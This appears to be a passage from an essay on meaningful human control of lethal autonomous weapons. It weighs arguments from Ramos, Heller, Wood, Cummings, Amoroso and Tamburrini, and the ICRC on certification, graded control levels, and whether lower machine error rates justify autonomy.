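
In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. He recalls that radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in and that his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

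Ramos argues that software compares what a sensor detects with patterns it has learned, without understanding any of it. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which from the surroundings and how people behave. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where a sensor has little to confuse with a target. He rejects them for close ground combat and doubts that more data or computing power would make them suitable for it.

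Ramos's example does little to support his conclusion that people should have the last word, since an experienced leader with elite troops, air support and several reports that agreed still got it wrong. Ramos himself thinks that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, which is a good reason to give commanders a machine's advice. But a weapon relying on the same intercepts and sightings might also have fired. Whether the machine should make the decision depends on how often it and the commander would each be wrong in such a place, and one firefight can't show that.

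Ramos may be right that targeting software doesn't understand what it sees, but what mattered to the Rangers on the ridge was whether the shooter picked the right target. If a weapon could do that reliably among civilians and rubble, its lack of understanding would no longer justify rejecting it everywhere, only distrusting it in unfamiliar situations.

### Soldiers as they are

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with idealized soldiers. He retells the story of the toy guns with a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. In his version, the boys are fifteen and their guns look real. The recruit may mistake the mother's fear for anger, or pull the trigger by reflex.

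People in danger rely on quick, intuitive thinking, which is prone to error, especially when they are stressed, angry or exhausted. Heller argues that a supervisor at a screen has many of the same weaknesses, along with automation bias. He would rather rely on the people who program and activate a weapon before the battle, when they have time to think.

But calm people also make mistakes. The programmers whose broad criteria led Patriot to misclassify a British jet as a missile had plenty of time, but they didn't know which war an army would use the system in. Deciding early helps only if the relevant facts are already known and won't change before the attack.

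Heller also judges machines more generously than soldiers. Part of his evidence is a security product that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty. Suppose this means it misses 5 percent of armed people and wrongly flags 5 percent of unarmed ones. In a street with 10 fighters and 500 civilians, it would flag 9 or 10 fighters and 25 civilians. An exhausted recruit might well do better. Heller reasonably expects the technology to keep improving, but his claim that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers is a forecast.

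The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that a government may go to war more readily if autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths and its own country's losses. He replies that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect, which is true but doesn't make the effect any smaller. If a weapon halves the wrongful deaths in each war but doubles the number of wars, the total number of wrongful deaths stays the same.

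### Control without supervision

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon that nobody can recall, just as someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without standing next to the heater. In one of his examples, a weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its user can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using heavy machinery. Wood says the weapon extends the user's will if the user knows its weaknesses and sets limits to suit them. By contrast, an officer who approves whatever a targeting program recommends has offloaded their will to the machine, even though the officer formally makes each choice.

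Wood calls a requirement for direct control over individual attacks a "ban in disguise". Such a requirement would prohibit missile defences that nobody objects to, and perhaps shells that split into several warheads, since nobody can foresee exactly what each warhead will encounter.

In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an ICRC essay that doesn't state the organisation's own position, Elke Schwarz argues that technology is more than a tool because it shapes how its users think. Fast weapons make hesitation look like a fault, and software leaves out whatever nobody has turned into data. Wood accepts part of this when he worries about officers who defer to targeting programs. A commander who lets software propose the search area and the target list could be deferring in the same way before the weapon takes off.

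Wood's idea of control also seems to shift. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls it, although with gross negligence, but elsewhere he requires users to understand a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. Control is worth demanding only if it includes that understanding, because otherwise anyone who can press a launch button has control.

He also rules out weapons that keep learning during a mission, assumes that users are trying to obey the law, and says he isn't arguing for autonomous weapons in general. Within those limits, he is persuasive. A weapon can be under control while nobody is watching it, but only if its user had good reason to expect what it would do.

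### Certification and planning

In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Planners had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, discusses the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), alongside the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq, in which one investigation counted 130 human errors.

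Cummings concluded that people should certify weapons and targets instead of trying to control each attack. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is lawful. Testers would certify that the weapon can identify the target, and respond to unexpected events, better than people can in similar circumstances. She thought that the Tomahawk missile already met this standard against well-mapped buildings. She judged the machine vision of 2019 far too unreliable for use against moving targets, since an image-recognition program could fail to recognise a bus lying on its side. But she argued that if a weapon proved better than people even against those targets, armed forces would be obliged to use it. She also wanted manufacturers to lose their protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

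Certification is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon errs in fewer than one attack in 100, testers need about 300 trials without an error. To show that it errs in fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. The trials also have to resemble combat, unlike the Sparrow missile's trials before the Vietnam War.

Merel Ekelhof's work focuses on the planning that precedes an attack. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she writes that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. She had already asked, in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), whether the operators of ordinary crewed weapons really have it. When a pilot bombs a building, a team has usually chosen the target for the pilot days or weeks earlier, and a senior official has approved it after consulting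 lawyers. Just Security's *Defining meaningful human control* points out that a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors. Few people would say that this pilot lacks control.

CNA, an American research organisation, similarly concluded from recent military operations that focusing on the final decision to fire would not protect civilians adequately (CNA, 2018). It recommended safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing. The Belgrade bombing supports this view, because a more attentive pilot would still have had the wrong coordinates.

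The planning argument is weaker when the target is not known in advance. The Dutch government has held that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accept this for known, fixed targets, but not for weapons that search for targets of opportunity. The Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone, can search for up to nine hours. If an enemy moves a mobile radar next to a school in that time, the attackers still owe the children a duty of care but can no longer fulfil it.

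### Different levels for different situations

Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose that the required level of control depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and its abilities. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person does | When it would be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | Always |
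| 3 | Approves or refuses a target that software has selected | By agreement, for planned attacks on known targets, or for attacks on people and crewed vehicles where there are no civilians |
| 4 | Watches and can stop the attack | By agreement, for defence against objects such as missiles |
| 5 | Sets the mission and takes no further part | Not allowed, unless the area and time are extremely limited |

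States would have to agree on every exception, and any weapon they hadn't discussed would stay at level 1 or 2. At every level, a person must be able to prevent errors, answer for the attack and make the moral decision to kill.

Under this scheme, a ship's gun could fire at missiles automatically while the crew watched. A pilot who locks a drone on to a truck would be at level 1. A drone that searches a valley for tanks would have to let a person choose the target, so it couldn't attack after losing its link. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also exclude Brimstone's original mode, in which the missile searches a marked area, though they call it a borderline case.

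The scheme fits the evidence about time and surroundings better than a single rule for all weapons. Its weak point is how states would agree on exceptions. If exceptions required consensus, as decisions in Geneva do, one government could block a sensible one for years. For example, a weapon that hunts crewless submarines far from land would stay under the strict default even though it endangers hardly anyone. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer this risk to the risk of states fielding harmful weapons before anyone has agreed to prohibit them.

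### The Red Cross position

The ICRC would prohibit two types of autonomous weapon and restrict all others. But in January 2019 its director-general, Yves Daccord, said in Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars* that "we should not go for banning". By August 2021, the ICRC was recommending a treaty that would ban some types, according to its *Autonomous weapons* (2021).

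One proposed ban covers unpredictable weapons. Gisel explained in ABC Color's *ONU y Cruz Roja* (2026) that a weapon is unpredictable when its operators can't anticipate its effects. The other ban covers weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Gisel considers a warship's missile defences on the high seas a relatively limited risk, because missiles are easy to recognise and a crew oversees the system. He is more worried about drones that hunt for radars, since a radar may stand on a structure that civilians also use.

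In a joint appeal, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* reported that experts at the time knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. If confirmed, the reported attack near Chasiv Yar would be such a case. After the November conference, the ICRC's Cordula Droege repeated that the aim was not to ban every autonomous weapon, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

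Both bans need sharper boundaries. Unpredictability is a matter of degree. Nobody knows where each fragment of a grenade will fly, as Wood notes, but soldiers know roughly how far the fragments reach. A workable test might be whether the user can predict what kinds of objects the weapon will attack, how many, and where.

If the ban on attacking people rests on dignity, it is hard to see why it should protect infantry but not tank crews, who are usually killed when a weapon destroys their tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by treating people and crewed vehicles alike. The ICRC's practical reasons are a better basis for distinguishing between them. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* (2021), ICRC president Peter Maurer asked how a weapon would spare injured soldiers if nobody was there to recognise them. A tank is easier to recognise as a target than a foot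 soldier, who may be surrendering, wounded or among civilians. But these reasons would lose force if sensors became good enough, and the ICRC would then have to rely on dignity.

### Whether effectiveness may count against control

A captain who loses sailors while waiting for human approval to fire will want to treat their deaths as an argument against requiring it. People who value human control as a way to reduce wrongful deaths should give this argument weight, because the sailors' deaths matter too. People who regard control as a duty will reply that protecting the crew does not justify letting a machine decide to kill, just as it would not justify shooting prisoners.

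However, the duty to have a human decide on an attack is owed to the people attacked, so it does not apply when the target is a missile or drone. Those who believe in the duty can therefore accept automatic fire at these targets and judge the risk to passing airliners by its likely consequences. They disagree with the other side mainly about weapons that attack people or crewed vehicles.

Some military losses matter more morally than others. Heller cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who holds that it is wrong to order soldiers to take unnecessary lethal risks. If an autonomous weapon can clear a trench with no more wrongful deaths than infantry would cause, the attacker has a moral reason to send it and spare its own soldiers. Saving money or ammunition is a much weaker reason to give up human control. Someone who thinks the duty to keep human control is strict could still refuse to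 send the weapon, but would then have to explain why the risk to the infantry is necessary.

States that agreed to ban blinding lasers gave up a weapon that might have won some engagements. They could consider that loss before they accepted the ban, but a commander bound by it can't cite the loss as a reason to use the weapon. A treaty on human control could work the same way. Governments would consider combat effectiveness when deciding whether the treaty should cover ships' guns, but a captain who broke it could not cite effectiveness as a defence.

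The law already requires some of what campaigners call meaningful human control. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that attackers must gather information about the target and the weapon's effects. They can't skip this to fight more effectively, so a loss of combat effectiveness is an argument only against requirements that a new rule would add, such as live human approval of attacks.

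### A weapon that errs less than people

Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 10 people in every 1,000 attacks, while an autonomous weapon doing the same job wrongly kills 6. Someone who wants human control only because it prevents wrongful deaths should prefer the weapon. Heller thinks the treaty duty to take constant care to spare civilians would even legally oblige a state to use it. Heyns, despite his objections, also thought such an obligation could exist.

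Another option is to have a person review the weapon's choices. If people and the weapon make different mistakes, a reviewer might prevent 3 of the 6 deaths but also block some correct attacks. A sceptic can also doubt that the figure will stay at 6 after the enemy has studied the weapon or a faulty software update has reached every copy. Combat records could resolve these doubts. A sceptic who would reject the weapon whatever the records showed is no longer treating human control as a means of preventing deaths.

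People who regard human control as a duty can still reject the weapon. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, says that one could oppose even a technologically perfect killer robot that fully obeyed the law. People who take this view have to accept that, without a better alternative, 4 more people will die in every 1,000 attacks if soldiers stay in charge. They can reply that a machine's decision wrongs its victim in a way that a soldier's honest mistake does not. But those 4 people have dignity too. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so the weapon lowers the risk for everyone in the town, and most of them would probably choose it if asked.

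Many critics accept limits to the duty. Sparrow regards autonomous weapons as wrong in themselves, but he grants that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using them. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser, who object that a weapon can't act for the right reasons, wrote that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection. Anyone who accepts such an exchange has to say how large the saving must be. A fixed number of lives makes a poor threshold, because the same weapon would be wrong in a short war and permissible in a long one. The weapon in the example saves 4 lives per 1,000 attacks, so it would meet a threshold of 100 lives only after 25,000 attacks. The threshold has to be a rate, such as half the wrongful deaths that soldiers would cause. The weapon in the example would miss that standard by one death per 1,000 attacks.
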